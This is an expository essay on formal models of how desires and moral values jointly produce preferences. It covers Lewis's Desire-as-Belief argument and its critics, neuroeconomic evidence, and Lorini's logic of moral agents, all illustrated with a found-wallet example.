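# Formal theories of how desires and moral considerations jointly motivate action

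## What must a formal theory of moral motivation explain?

Moral motivation is the tendency of people to act on their judgments about what is right or good. Someone who judges that she ought to keep a promise usually feels some pull towards keeping it. If an argument then persuades her that helping a stranger matters more, the pull usually shifts with the judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) treats this regular shifting as the basic phenomenon. Philosophers have long argued about where the pull comes from. They have said much less about its strength, agreeing that people do not always act on it but taking no position beyond that.

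A formal theory of moral motivation specifies, in logic or mathematics, how an agent's desires and moral values together produce a ranking of options and then an action. When a desire and a moral consideration favor different options, the theory must determine which prevails, or at least specify what that depends on. Logicians, philosophers, economists and computer scientists have built such theories, and they disagree about both the form of the rule for combining desires and moral values and the numbers that go into it.

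### Beliefs, desires and moral values

The usual starting point is a contrast between belief and desire, which philosophers illustrate with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, described by Thompson (1998) in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and records what he puts in his basket. If the detective's record doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects the record, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the shopper changes what is in the basket. A belief is like the detective's record, because a mismatch with the world counts against it, while a desire is like the shopper's list, because a mismatch is no objection to it and it is up to the agent to change the world. Philosophers say that belief has a mind-to-world direction of fit and desire has a world-to-mind direction of fit.

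The direction-of-fit metaphor is hard to turn into a definition. The philosopher Michael Smith proposed distinguishing beliefs from desires by how they respond when an agent perceives that something is not so. The belief that it is so tends to disappear, while the desire that it be so tends to persist. Sobel and Copp raise the worry that this changes the subject, since the original idea concerned how beliefs and desires depend on the facts, and Smith's test concerns how they respond to another state of mind. The contrast still works well enough for clear cases.

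Emiliano Lorini gives both desires and moral values a world-to-mind direction of fit. In *Logics for Games, Emotions and Institutions* (2017), he describes a desire as the anticipation of a pleasant state of affairs, which attracts the agent and moves her to bring it about. A person who wants sushi enjoys imagining the meal, so she goes to the restaurant. Following John Locke, Lorini adds that people desire only what they take to be absent, so a strong desire is also a kind of discomfort. A moral value is a state of affairs that the agent holds to be good in itself and worth promoting, even if she feels no pleasure when she fulfills it and no pain when she violates it. Some values may be innate, and others begin as the rules of a group. For example, a citizen who identifies with her country may come to hold that she ought to pay her taxes, and then fear of punishment is no longer her only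 motive for paying.

Lorini's account of moral values is slightly ambiguous. He classes them with desires, yet he explains having one as thinking that a state of affairs ought to be promoted, which sounds like a belief. The difference need not affect a calculation, but it has mattered to philosophers, as the next part of the section explains.

The remaining terms describe what desires and moral values lead to. A preference is the agent's overall ranking of her options, after desires and moral values have both had their effect. Utility is a number that represents how strongly she prefers an option. Hartner (2014), in *From desire to subjective value*, points out that some economists regard utility as a real psychological quantity and others as a mere index of the choices people make. A theory of moral motivation leans towards the psychological reading, because it tries to explain the ranking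 by the desires and moral values that produce it. A goal is a state of affairs that the agent prefers to its absence and believes possible. An intention is a commitment, formed by a decision, to perform an action now or later. For example, someone whose goal is to be in Brussels by two o'clock may intend to walk to the station and take the ten o'clock train.

### Two disputes about moral judgment

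According to the Humean theory of motivation, no belief moves anyone to act without the help of a desire or some similar state. Suppose two people believe they have a duty to contribute to famine relief, but only one feels any inclination to do so and writes a cheque to Oxfam. A Humean can easily explain this by saying that they share a belief but differ in a desire. Anti-Humeans, who hold that a moral belief can motivate by itself or can produce the desire it needs, answer that the two must differ in some further belief, or that a competing motive overpowers the second person's moral one. Humeans also appeal to direction of fit. They argue that motivation requires a state that the world has to match, whereas a belief has to match the world, so a motivating belief would need to have both directions of fit. The philosopher Margaret Little replies that a single state can have both without contradiction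 if it has two objects, so that the agent believes that something ought to be promoted and desires that it come about. David Lewis gave a formal argument against one anti-Humean thesis, that people desire things to the extent that they believe them good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves the wider dispute open, partly because it is unclear whether concepts, experiments or some larger theory of agency could settle it.

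The other dispute concerns whether moral judgment necessarily motivates. Hartner's example is a person who insists that giving part of his salary to famine relief is the right thing to do, but feels no motivation to give. Internalists conclude that he does not sincerely believe what he claims, unless something like depression or weakness of will has interfered. Externalists accept that he believes it and does not care. Smith's main argument for internalism is that people's motivation reliably changes when their moral judgments do. If a protester outside an abortion clinic becomes convinced that abortion is permissible, everyone expects her to stop protesting, as internalism predicts. An externalist can explain the same change by a standing desire to do what is right. Smith finds such a desire fetishistic, since good people care directly about justice or about their friends. Externalists respond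 that a person can care about those things and about doing right as well. The test case for both sides is the amoralist, who seems to make moral judgments but remains indifferent to them. Of the 1,429 philosophers who answered the question in a 2020 survey, 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism and 39 per cent externalism, according to PhilPeople's *Moral motivation*.

A formal theory can stay neutral between Humean and anti-Humean accounts of motivation. Its rule takes desires and moral values as separate inputs, and a Humean may read the values as desires of a special kind while an anti-Humean reads them as beliefs with motivating force. It is harder to stay neutral about the amoralist, who holds moral values but is not moved by them. *A Formal Theory of Moral Agents* (Lorini 2017) uses a scale of moral sensitivity that starts at zero, and an agent at zero ranks her options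 by her desires alone, whatever values she holds. An externalist can accept such an agent. An internalist would have to exclude zero from the scale or deny that an agent at zero really holds the values.

### A wallet at the station

We can compare the rival theories using one example. Ruth finds a wallet at a station just before her train leaves. She can keep it, leave it at the counter, or miss her train to return it to its owner in person. She has two desires, to have the cash and to catch the train. She also has two moral values, that the wallet is not stolen and that the owner is certain to get it back. Leaving the wallet at the counter respects the first value but falls short of the second, because the wallet may never reach its owner.

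Each option has two scores out of ten. Desirability measures how well the option satisfies Ruth's desires, and ideality measures how well it fulfils her moral values.

| Option | Desires satisfied | Values fulfilled | Desirability | Ideality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | cash, train | none | 10 | 0 |
| Leave it at the counter | train | not stolen | 4 | 4 |
| Return it in person | none | not stolen, certain return | 0 | 10 |

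The scores are stipulated but consistent with each other. If the cash is worth 6 points to Ruth and the train 4, the desirability column follows by addition. The ideality column follows in the same way from 4 points for the wallet not being stolen and 6 for its certain return.

### From two scores to one choice

A formal theory must first supply a rule that turns Ruth's two columns into a single ranking. Which rules are available depends on whether the scores are ordinal or cardinal. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the scores is meaningful, so Ruth's desirability scores of 10, 4 and 0 could be replaced by 3, 2 and 1, or by their own squares, 100, 16 and 0, without losing information. On a cardinal scale, the relative sizes of the gaps are meaningful too. The step from 4 to 10 is one and a half times the step from 0 to 4. Doubling every score and adding five preserves that ratio, since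 the scores become 25, 13 and 5, with gaps of 12 and 8. Squaring the scores changes it, since the gaps become 84 and 16.

The two most common rules make different demands on the numbers, and a choice between flats shows how. Suppose a tenant scores flat A at 9 for size and 2 for quiet, and flat B at 5 for each. A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results:

- With a weight of ½ on both criteria, A gets 5.5 and B gets 5, so the tenant takes A.
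- With ¼ on size and ¾ on quiet, A gets 3.75 and B still gets 5, so she takes B.

If A's score for size drops from 9 to 6, A is still the larger flat, so the order on size is unchanged. But with equal weights, A now scores 4 overall and loses to B. A weighted sum therefore needs cardinal scores. It also needs a rate of exchange between the scales, so that a point of quiet is worth some definite amount of size.

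A lexicographic order needs neither. A lower criterion matters only when all higher criteria are tied, just as the second letters of two words affect their order in a dictionary only when the first letters match. If quiet comes first, the tenant prefers B to A because B scores 5 for quiet and A scores 2. This would be true even if A scored 1,000 for size. A third flat with 7 for size and 5 for quiet would tie with B on quiet and beat it on size.

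For Ruth, a weighted sum takes the form

U = (1 − w) × desirability + w × ideality,

where U is the utility of an option and w, a number between 0 and 1, is the moral weight. Lorini's logic of moral agents contains a rule of this family. A lexicographic theory might instead put ideality as a whole above desirability, or it might rank Ruth's values and desires one by one, which is why the table lists them separately.

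### How agents differ

Another passenger with the same desires and values as Ruth might still do something else with the wallet. Lorini describes two extremes. A purely hedonistic agent maximises the satisfaction of her desires, and a purely moral agent maximises the fulfilment of her values. Other agents fall between the two, and the more an agent's values affect the utility of her options, the greater her moral sensitivity. Lorini treats moral sensitivity as a personality trait that people inherit or acquire from their culture, and that a designer sets in an artificial agent.

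A theory should distinguish low sensitivity from different values. A passenger who sees nothing wrong with keeping lost property gives keeping the wallet a high ideality score, and he may be very sensitive to the values he has. A passenger who shares all of Ruth's values but cares little about any of them has the same ideality scores as she does, but a small moral weight. Both men pocket the wallet, so their choice alone does not show whose values differ from Ruth's and who is less sensitive to them. Measuring sensitivity therefore requires independent evidence about what the agent values.

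### Two kinds of conflict

Lorini distinguishes moral dilemmas in which two moral values conflict from those in which a moral value conflicts with a desire. In an example of the first kind, a soldier feels obliged to kill his enemies because that is the only way to defend his country, but as a Catholic he also feels obliged not to kill. In an example of the second, Adam and Eve want to eat the forbidden fruit but have a moral obligation not to.

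A moral weight sets how much ideality counts against desirability, so it bears directly on the case of Adam and Eve. It can't resolve the soldier's conflict, because both of his obligations are part of the ideality score and raising the weight makes them more pressing in the same proportion. Resolving his conflict requires ranking or scoring the values themselves, and perhaps no fixed ranking will be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) discusses a student in occupied Paris who asked Jean-Paul Sartre whether to stay with his mother, who would otherwise be alone, or join the Free French in England. It argues that even a moral theory with priority rules is unlikely to cover every such case.

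Ruth faces the same kind of problem as Adam and Eve, because returning the wallet in person fulfils both her values and keeping it satisfies both her desires. If she had promised to meet a child off that train, she would face the soldier's problem as well, because catching the train would also be a moral matter and her values would conflict.

### Failing to act on one's judgment

Suppose Ruth judges that she ought to return a wallet but keeps it. She may be moved by the judgment but want the cash more, so that she ranks keeping the wallet highest overall and acts on that ranking. She may be depressed, so that the judgment no longer moves her as it usually would. Or she may show weakness of will, concluding that returning the wallet is better all things considered, including her own wishes, but keeping it anyway.

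A theory with a single ranking can describe the first of these Ruths but has trouble with the last. If a person's preferences sum up everything that matters to her, and she always chooses what she prefers, then she never chooses what she ranks lower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* quotes Socrates' claim in Plato's *Protagoras* that no one who knows or believes that a better course is open to him continues on the worse one. A single-ranking theory makes this claim true by definition, yet most people think they have counterexamples from their own lives.

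One solution is to give the agent two judgments. As Tenenbaum explains, Donald Davidson held that the weak-willed agent judges one option better all things considered but judges the other better outright, and acts on the outright judgment. Many philosophers reject this description. In other models, the agent's ranking of the options changes over time. In The Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, Nora Heinzelmann uses delay discounting, a model of how preferences change over time, to predict when they will reverse, and Neil Levy argues that the judgment itself changes. On either account, Ruth could sincerely plan, on her way to the station, to hand in anything she found, and then rank the options differently once she was holding the wallet.

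Philosophers who write about weakness of will mostly mean single actions rather than a character trait, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will*. Moral sensitivity, by contrast, is a trait. A fixed moral weight applied to the same scores always yields the same ranking. It can therefore describe a person who regularly puts money before honesty, but it cannot by itself explain why an honest person lapses once.

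## Can a moral belief motivate without a separate desire?

Lewis (1988), in *Desire as belief*, defended the Humean theory of motivation against opponents who think that believing something good necessarily brings a desire for it. He expressed this view as an equation and argued that the equation conflicts with decision theory, the mathematical account of how a rational agent's beliefs and desires fit together.

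### The Desire-as-Belief thesis

According to the Desire-as-Belief thesis, a rational agent desires a state of affairs A exactly as strongly as she believes that A is good:

V(A) = P(A is good).

P measures the agent's confidence in each claim and V measures the strength of her desires, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If Ruth is 70 per cent confident that it is good for the wallet's owner to get it back, her desire that he get it back has a strength of 0.7. "Desire" here covers everything that moves an agent, so V corresponds to the overall utility of Ruth's options, not to their desirability, which reflected only her attraction to the cash and the train.

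Lewis used the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which V(A) is the average value of the ways A could come about, weighted by how likely each is if A is true. Suppose catching a punctual train has a V of 0.8 for Ruth, and catching a late one has a V of 0.4. If she thinks any train she catches has a one in four chance of being late, catching the train has a V of 0.7. When she learns something new, she rules out the possibilities that conflict with it and scales up the probabilities of the others in proportion. This way of revising beliefs is called conditionalisation.

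### Lewis's proofs

Lewis gave two main proofs, which Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, compare. The 1988 proof concerns an agent whose confidence in various claims shifts without reaching certainty. After such a shift, her belief that A is good changes according to one formula and her desire for A according to another, so the two sides of the equation come apart. Lewis later called this proof needlessly complicated and published a simpler one in 1996. It has three premises:

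- The Desire-as-Belief equation holds both before and after the agent learns anything.
- Learning that A is true doesn't change how strongly she desires A. Philosophers call this premise invariance.
- She revises her beliefs by conditionalisation.

Suppose the agent learns that A is true. By the equation, the strength of her desire for A now equals the probability that A is good given A. By invariance, it also equals its old strength, which was the probability that A is good. These two probabilities must therefore be the same:

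P(A is good | A) = P(A is good).

A and "A is good" must be independent, meaning that learning A never changes her confidence that A is good. They may well be independent at one moment, but ordinary learning can make them dependent.

Suppose Ruth has left the wallet at the counter. She suspects that the man whose card is in it stole the cash, so she isn't sure it would be good if he got it back. Let A be the claim that he gets it back. A and "A is good" can each be true or false, and she starts by giving the four combinations equal probability. Then a clerk who knows the whole story tells her only that at least one of the two claims is true.

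| Possibility | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| He gets it back, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He gets it back, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He doesn't get it back, but it would be good if he did | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He doesn't get it back, and it would not be good if he did | 1/4 | 0 |

Before the news, Ruth's confidence that A is good is 1/2, and it would still be 1/2 if she learned that A is true. After the news, her confidence that A is good rises to 2/3. But the man gets his wallet back in two equally likely possibilities, and A is good in only one of them, so her confidence that A is good given A is still 1/2. The equation therefore implies that she now desires A with strength 2/3, but would desire it with strength 1/2 if she learned that it was true. Invariance requires those two strengths to be equal.

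The same problem arises whenever an agent is unsure whether A is true and whether A is good, and thinks that both claims might be false. Replacing the equation with a rough equality doesn't help. If Ruth had started with a confidence of 1 per cent in each claim, the clerk's news would have raised her confidence that A is good to about 50 per cent, but her confidence that A is good given that A is true would have stayed at 1 per cent.

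### Changing the equation or restricting the news

Campbell (2017) says in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* that most critics accept Lewis's proof but dispute how much it matters. Campbell himself thinks that one of the proof's essential assumptions is false by Lewis's own principles.

The philosopher Huw Price proposed the smallest change to the equation, which is to make the strength of a desire for A equal the agent's confidence that A is good *given that A is true*. In Ruth's case this confidence is 1/2 both before and after the clerk's news, and it stays at 1/2 if she then learns that the man has his wallet. The contradiction disappears because learning A never changes a probability that already assumes A.

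Price has to give up the simple link between desiring something and believing it good. Suppose a patient doubts that a drug would be good for her, but trusts her doctor to prescribe it only if it would be. She has low confidence that a prescription would be good, because she expects not to need one, but high confidence that it would be good given that she receives one. Price's equation matches her desire to this conditional confidence.

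Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, keep the original equation but restrict the claims it applies to. They describe each possible world by two components, all the ordinary facts and all the facts about what is good, and assume that the agent treats the two as independent. If she learns only ordinary facts, her beliefs about what is good and her desires stay the same. The clerk's news causes trouble because it mixes the two components, telling Ruth that either the man has his wallet or it would be good if he did.

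This construction shows that the equation and invariance can both hold in non-trivial cases. But the independence it assumes is very demanding. What a friend says is an ordinary fact, so hearing from a wise friend that she was wrong could never change such an agent's mind about what is good. Bradley and List don't claim that the separation is always possible. Where facts and values are correlated, they think a defender of Desire-as-Belief should give up invariance instead, since learning A would naturally change someone's opinion of A if A is evidence about its own goodness.

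### Does a desire survive its satisfaction?

Lewis defended invariance by considering possibilities described in complete detail. He argued that a complete description includes the truth about what is good, so nobody needs to consult her own opinions to evaluate the possibility. His example is a world in which pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer terribly forever. He said he valued this possibility highly because it would be good by its own standard, although he gave it negligible probability.

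Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, reply that a description complete enough for this argument would have to include a claim about its own goodness. Someone can accept that rain tomorrow would be good without accepting any claim about whether it would be good for rain to be good, let alone a self-evaluating description of a whole world.

They also argue that invariance contradicts the usual interpretation of V in Jeffrey's theory, as a measure of how welcome a piece of news would be. Suppose catching the train is 10 points better for Ruth than missing it, and zero represents no news. If she is 60 per cent confident of catching it, the news that she will catch it is worth 4 points and the news that she will miss it is worth −6, since their probability-weighted average must be zero. At 90 per cent, the values are 1 and −9. Once she is certain of catching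 it, the news that she will is worth nothing. Economists get a similar result when they measure a desire by what someone would give up to satisfy it, because nobody pays for what she already has. Socrates makes the same point in Plato's *Symposium*, and it fits Locke's account too.

Stefánsson notes in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* (2014) that Jeffrey nevertheless accepted a thesis that implies invariance. The disagreement is largely about what V measures. Wolfgang Schwarz shows that invariance follows if the value of each possible world is fixed. Learning A doesn't change the relative probabilities of the worlds in which A is true, so their average value stays the same. Invariance fails if V measures how much better A is than the agent expected, because learning A changes her expectations.

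Rejecting invariance blocks Lewis's proof, but it creates a problem for the simple equation. If every desire falls to the same neutral level once the agent is certain it is satisfied, then her confidence that the thing is good must fall to that level too. Ruth would have to become less sure that it is good for an honest owner to have his wallet, merely because he has it. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that only the zero point of the scale has moved, and the ranking of outcomes is unchanged. This is a good answer if the number measures *how good* something is, since the zero point of such a scale can move, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit place zero at different temperatures, but it is less convincing if the number is a probability, because 0 and 1 have fixed meanings on that scale.

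### Degrees of goodness

Bradley and Stefánsson have another objection to the simple equation, which doesn't depend on invariance. Two friends, Ann and Bob, fall off a boat and may drown. The sailor left on board is 95 per cent confident that it would be good if Ann survived, so by the equation his desire for her survival has a strength of 0.95. But he thinks it would be about twice as desirable for both of them to survive. That desire would need a strength of about 1.9, which the equation can't allow because it sets the strength of a desire equal to a probability, and no probability is greater than 1.

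"Twice as desirable" here means that the sailor is indifferent between Ann's certain survival and a coin toss that saves both friends on heads and neither on tails. If the equation holds, he can be at most 50 per cent confident that Ann's survival would be good. With six friends in the water, the limit for each would be one in six. Price's version fails for the same reason, since a conditional probability can't be greater than 1 either.

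The example also counts against one way of escaping Lewis's proof. *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (Byrne and Hájek 1997) proves a stronger version of Lewis's result but suggests that an anti-Humean could adopt causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would cause instead of by what it is evidence for. Invariance fails there too, but saving both friends still has about twice the value of saving one, so a causal version of the simple equation has the same limit.

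Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, avoids the problem by letting goodness come in degrees. On his Desire-as-Expectation thesis, a rational agent desires A as strongly as the amount of good she expects if A is true:

V(A) = the sum, over every degree g, of g × P(the world is good to degree g | A).

Suppose the sailor is 95 per cent confident that a world where only Ann survives is good to degree 5, and that one where both friends survive is good to degree 10. If he assigns the remaining 5 per cent to degree 0 in each case, his desires have strengths of 4.75 and 9.5. His desire that both survive is then twice as strong as his desire that only Ann survives, even though he is nearly certain that her survival alone would be good.

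Broome's thesis follows from Jeffrey's averaging formula once the possible worlds are sorted by how good they are, so Humeans and anti-Humeans can both accept it. A Humean thinks that people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is, and an anti-Humean denies this. An anti-Humean who adopts Broome's equation keeps a connection between desires and beliefs about goodness, but can't use the equation to show that the desires depend on the beliefs.

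Broome's equation uses probabilities conditional on A, so it seems to imply invariance, which Bradley and Stefánsson reject. They resolve this by letting a world's degree of goodness change as the agent learns. For example, the worlds in which Ruth catches her train have a goodness of +4 while she is 60 per cent confident of catching it, and 0 once she is certain.

### Letting the meaning of "good" shift

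Hájek and Pettit also let the content of claims about goodness change, but they apply the idea to the original equation. Lewis assumed that "A is good" expresses the same claim for every agent at all times, which some theories of ethics deny. On one such theory, which G. E. Moore called subjectivism, someone who calls an outcome good is saying that she approves of it. Ruth's sentence "it is good that he gets his wallet back" is then about Ruth, and it may express a different claim once her attitudes change. The clerk's news need not produce a contradiction, because the claim whose probability rose to 2/3 may no longer be the one Ruth's sentence expresses.

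Lewis thought this solution too easy. If the relevant claim can change with every change in the agent's mind, some claim will almost trivially have a probability equal to the strength of her desire, and there is no reason to say that this claim is about objective goodness. Hájek and Pettit reply that several theories give independent reasons for the claim to change. On one form of consequentialism, the right act for a person is the one that produces the most good according to her own probabilities, so what is right for Ruth can change when she learns something about the cash, even if the standard of goodness stays fixed. They argue that non-consequentialists can say something similar, since an agent determined not to harm anyone still has to estimate which acts would be harmless.

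This reply is more plausible for "right" than for "good". If "good" means "I approve of it", Ruth and a friend who disagree about the wallet aren't contradicting each other, since each is accurately reporting their own attitude. Hájek and Pettit answer that people usually assume they are like each other, so a difference in approval suggests one of them has made a mistake and gives them something to discuss. That explains why they would keep talking, but it doesn't make their statements contradict each other.

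### What remains of internalism

Lewis's result doesn't refute anti-Humeanism. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that the Desire-as-Belief thesis concerns rational agents, and that ordinary people often desire things they don't believe to be good. Humeans can accept that rationality requires certain beliefs and desires to go together, since they deny only that a belief can motivate without a desire. Humeanism is therefore compatible with the thesis and doesn't follow from its falsity. Bromwich, for instance, argues that all beliefs, moral or not, can motivate without a conceptually independent desire, and this claim doesn't depend on equating the strength of beliefs with the strength of desires.

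Internalism also survives in its usual form, on which anyone who judges an act right has some motivation to do it. Suppose Ruth is certain that returning the wallet is good. She is then equally certain that it is good given that she returns it, so the two probabilities in Lewis's proof can't differ. An internalist can say that she must have some desire to return it, without saying how strong the desire is. An internalist who also wants to say that motivation rises and falls with confidence can use Price's or Broome's equation.

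### Evidence from neuroeconomics

Lewis and his critics take beliefs and desires for granted, but Hartner questions whether these categories help to explain choice at all. He draws on neuroeconomics, which combines economic models of decision with recordings of brain activity. Its central quantity is subjective value, defined as the average firing rate of particular groups of neurons whose activity predicts what an animal or person will choose. Subjective value rises in proportion to expected utility when people choose as expected utility theory predicts, and it still tracks their choices when they violate the theory.

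Hartner's main evidence comes from experiments by Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad, who offered monkeys different juices in varying amounts. The monkeys' choices showed how much of one juice was worth a given amount of another. The researchers studied 931 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Some neurons' firing tracked the value of a juice on offer, while others' tracked the value of the juice the monkey chose. In a later experiment with 557 neurons, the responses to each juice stayed largely the same whichever other juices were available. This suggests that the brain represents the values of different goods on a common scale.

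Hartner argues that the Humean theory fits these findings badly. If a desire is a subjective value, the theory is trivially true, because every option has some subjective value, including the ones the agent rejects. If a desire is a utility, it often fails to predict choice. One could instead treat utilities as beliefs about what the options are worth, but Hartner thinks this reverses the Humean view, which says that beliefs motivate only with the help of desires. He concludes that neuroeconomists don't need beliefs and desires to explain choice, but not that beliefs and desires are unreal.

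A Humean has a good reply to the charge of triviality, which is that a difference in strength between two desires can explain why an agent chose one option over another, even though the mere presence of a desire can't. The experiments also don't test the point in dispute, because a monkey choosing between juices has no moral belief that could compete with its thirst. Hartner notes that brain-imaging studies find activity in some of the same regions when people make moral judgments, but this overlap doesn't show that moral beliefs and desires contribute to value in the same way. Even if every option ends up with a value on one scale, that value might come from desires alone or partly from beliefs about what is good.

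### Moral value as a separate input

A model with separate scores for desires and moral values doesn't need the Desire-as-Belief equation. In the weighted sum for the wallet, if the moral weight w is below 1, Ruth's desires also contribute to an option's utility, so that utility doesn't have to match her confidence that the option is good. She can be certain that returning the wallet in person is morally best and still prefer to keep it.

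If w is 1, only ideality counts, and it matters what the ideality score measures. If it were ten times Ruth's probability that an option is good, she would satisfy the simple equation apart from the change of scale, and would face both Lewis's proof and the drowning example. A score for *how fully* an option fulfils her values avoids both problems, and can also handle moral uncertainty in the way Broome suggests. Suppose Ruth isn't sure whether it matters morally that the owner is certain to get his wallet back. Returning it in person has an ideality of 10 if it does matter and 4 if it doesn't, so at even odds its expected ideality is 7.

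Such a model can also be used without settling whether invariance is true. If Ruth's scores are measured from a new zero point whenever her expectations change, every option's score rises or falls by the same amount, so her ranking of the three options stays the same.

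## How can desires and moral values be added into one preference?

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1982), the economist John Harsanyi held that each person has two sets of preferences, personal and moral. He had earlier called the moral ones ethical. Personal preferences guide most everyday choices. They need not be selfish, but they give extra weight to the person herself, her family and her friends. Moral preferences give everyone's interests the same weight. To discover her moral preferences, a person imagines that she has an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position and asks which outcome she would then choose.

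Suppose keeping the wallet would give Ruth a utility of 10 and its owner 0, while returning it would give Ruth 0 and the owner 14. Ruth may well personally prefer to keep it. But if she had an even chance of being herself or the owner, her expected utility would be 5 from keeping it and 7 from returning it, so her moral preference is to return it. Harsanyi used this kind of reasoning to support utilitarianism. He also supported it with an aggregation theorem, which Greaves defends against its critics in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*.

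Harsanyi's distinction gives Ruth two rankings of the same options but no rule for merging them. Merging them would also be difficult, because her personal preferences already reflect whatever guides her everyday choices. If that includes honesty, adding her moral preferences would count honesty twice.

Lorini credits Harsanyi with what he calls the dual view of morality, on which desires and moral values separately influence preference. He contrasts it with Amartya Sen's view that morality ranks whole preference orderings. Lorini's own version avoids counting the same motive twice because he defines a desire as an attraction to something pleasant. If Ruth is honest only because she values honesty, her honesty affects her preference only through her values.

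Lorini doesn't require moral values to be impartial. Many of them begin as a group's norms, so someone moved only by her moral values could still favor her compatriots. Harsanyi's moral ranking always includes the agent's own pleasure, as one person's among many, whereas a purely moral agent in Lorini's sense ignores her own pleasure unless she considers it morally good.

### What the logic can express

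Lorini developed the theory in two papers. The earlier one, *On the logical foundations of moral agency* (2012), uses a variant of STIT ("sees to it that") logic. In STIT logic, many futures are open at any moment, and each action available to an agent rules out some of them. An agent sees to it that something is true if it is true in every future her action leaves open.

If Ruth returns the wallet in person, she sees to it that the owner gets it back. If she leaves it at the counter, a clerk loses it in some of the remaining possible futures, so she doesn't see to its return even if the owner collects it the next morning. Standard STIT logic describes actions only by what they guarantee. Lorini's variant also names actions, so a formula can express both which action Ruth performs and what it brings about.

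Lorini describes the logic in the later paper, *A logic for reasoning about moral agents* (2016), as similar to the belief-desire-intention models that computer scientists use to design artificial agents. He wanted it to cover both how desires and values lead to preferences and how preferences and beliefs lead to decisions. The part about preferences needs only a few kinds of formula. In the table, *i* is an agent and φ and ψ are states of affairs.

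| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Desᵢᵏ φ | *i* desires φ with strength *k* |
| Valᵢᵏ φ | φ is a moral value of *i* with strength *k* |
| moralSensit(*i*, *m*) | *i*'s moral sensitivity is *m* |
| ψ <ᵢ φ, marked "Pls" | φ is more desirable than ψ for *i* |
| ψ <ᵢ φ, marked "Idl" | φ is more ideal than ψ for *i* |
| ψ <ᵢ φ, marked "Util" | *i* prefers φ to ψ |

"Pls" presumably stands for pleasure, in line with Lorini's view of desire. The strengths and the moral sensitivity are numbers on a scale from 0 to a highest value, max.

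Logicians interpret such formulas with models. A model is a complete description of a case. For this language, it specifies which situations are possible, what each agent can do and believes in them, how strong her desires and values are, and how sensitive she is to morality. "Ruth prefers returning the wallet to keeping it" is true in some models and false in others. A formula is valid if it is true in every model. Lorini's main results about preference are valid formulas, so they hold for any agent, whatever she wants or values.

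The formulas compare states of affairs, but Ruth has to choose between actions that each affect several states of affairs. To apply the theory to her choice, we can treat each option as one large state of affairs that includes everything that would follow from it, and use its total desirability and total ideality.

### The weighted sum

In *A Formal Theory of Moral Agents*, which summarises both papers, Lorini compares states of affairs by sums of this form:

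utility = (max − m) × desirability + m × ideality.

Here m is the agent's moral weight. The rule is the weighted sum from the wallet example on a different scale. Dividing everything by max converts m into a number w between 0 and 1 without changing any ranking. For example, if max is 10, an m of 3 corresponds to a w of 0.3.

The two multipliers always add up to max, so an agent can't become more sensitive to morality without becoming less sensitive to her desires. Their ratio determines how much ideality makes up for a lost point of desirability. When max is 10 and m is 2, a point of desirability adds 8 to an option's utility and a point of ideality adds 2, so it takes four points of ideality to make up for one of desirability. When m is 8, it takes four points of desirability to make up for one of ideality. When m is 5, a point of either adds the same amount of utility.

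If an agent's moral sensitivity, m, is 0, her utility is max × desirability, and she is purely hedonistic. Lorini states as a valid formula that such an agent prefers φ to ψ if φ is more desirable for her. If m equals max, the top of the scale, her utility is max × ideality, and she is purely moral. By the corresponding formula, she prefers φ to ψ if φ is more ideal for her.

Lorini's two formulas don't cover ties. The weighted sum does, and its implications are harsher than the labels "hedonistic" and "moral" suggest. Suppose a purely hedonistic passenger has decided to leave a wallet at the counter and could mention the name on the card, which would help the clerk find the owner. He values the owner's getting the wallet back, but if mentioning the name is just as pleasant as not mentioning it, both options have the same utility for him and he is indifferent between them. Similarly, a purely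 moral agent is indifferent between two equally good ways of spending an afternoon, even if one of them would bore her. Many people would expect a selfish person to be decent when it doesn't reduce his own pleasure, and a saint to take the more enjoyable of two equally good courses. Lorini's formulas allow both preferences, but the weighted sum doesn't.

### When desires or values settle the matter alone

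For agents between the two ends, Lorini asks when it is possible to predict a preference from desires alone. Suppose an agent desires φ with strength k and ψ with the lower strength g. She certainly prefers φ if

(max − m) × k > m × h + (max − m) × g for every h on the scale.

The left side is the utility φ gets from desirability alone. The right side is the utility of ψ if its ideality is h. The inequality has to hold for every h, including max, so it covers the worst case for φ, in which φ fulfils none of the agent's values and ψ fulfils them completely. If φ still has the higher utility, we can rank it above ψ without knowing anything about her values.

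For example, a football supporter can spend Saturday watching a cup final, which he desires with strength 8, or working a shift at a food bank, which he desires with strength 2. If max is 10 and his m is 3, the final gets at least 7 × 8 = 56 from desirability. The food bank gets 7 × 2 = 14 from desirability and at most 3 × 10 = 30 from ideality, for a total of at most 44, so he watches the final whatever his moral values. If his m is 4, the final gets at least 48 and the food bank can get up to 12 + 40 = 52, so his choice also depends on his moral values.

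Lorini's condition for values is the mirror image. An agent who values φ with strength k and ψ with strength g certainly prefers φ if

m × k > m × g + (max − m) × h for every h on the scale.

If the supporter's values favor the food bank over the final by 8 to 2 and m is 7, the food bank scores at least 56. The final scores at most 44, with 14 from ideality and up to 30 from desirability. He therefore works the shift even if he would love to see the final and dreads the food bank. If m is 6, the food bank is guaranteed only 48 and the final could score 52, so he could choose the final.

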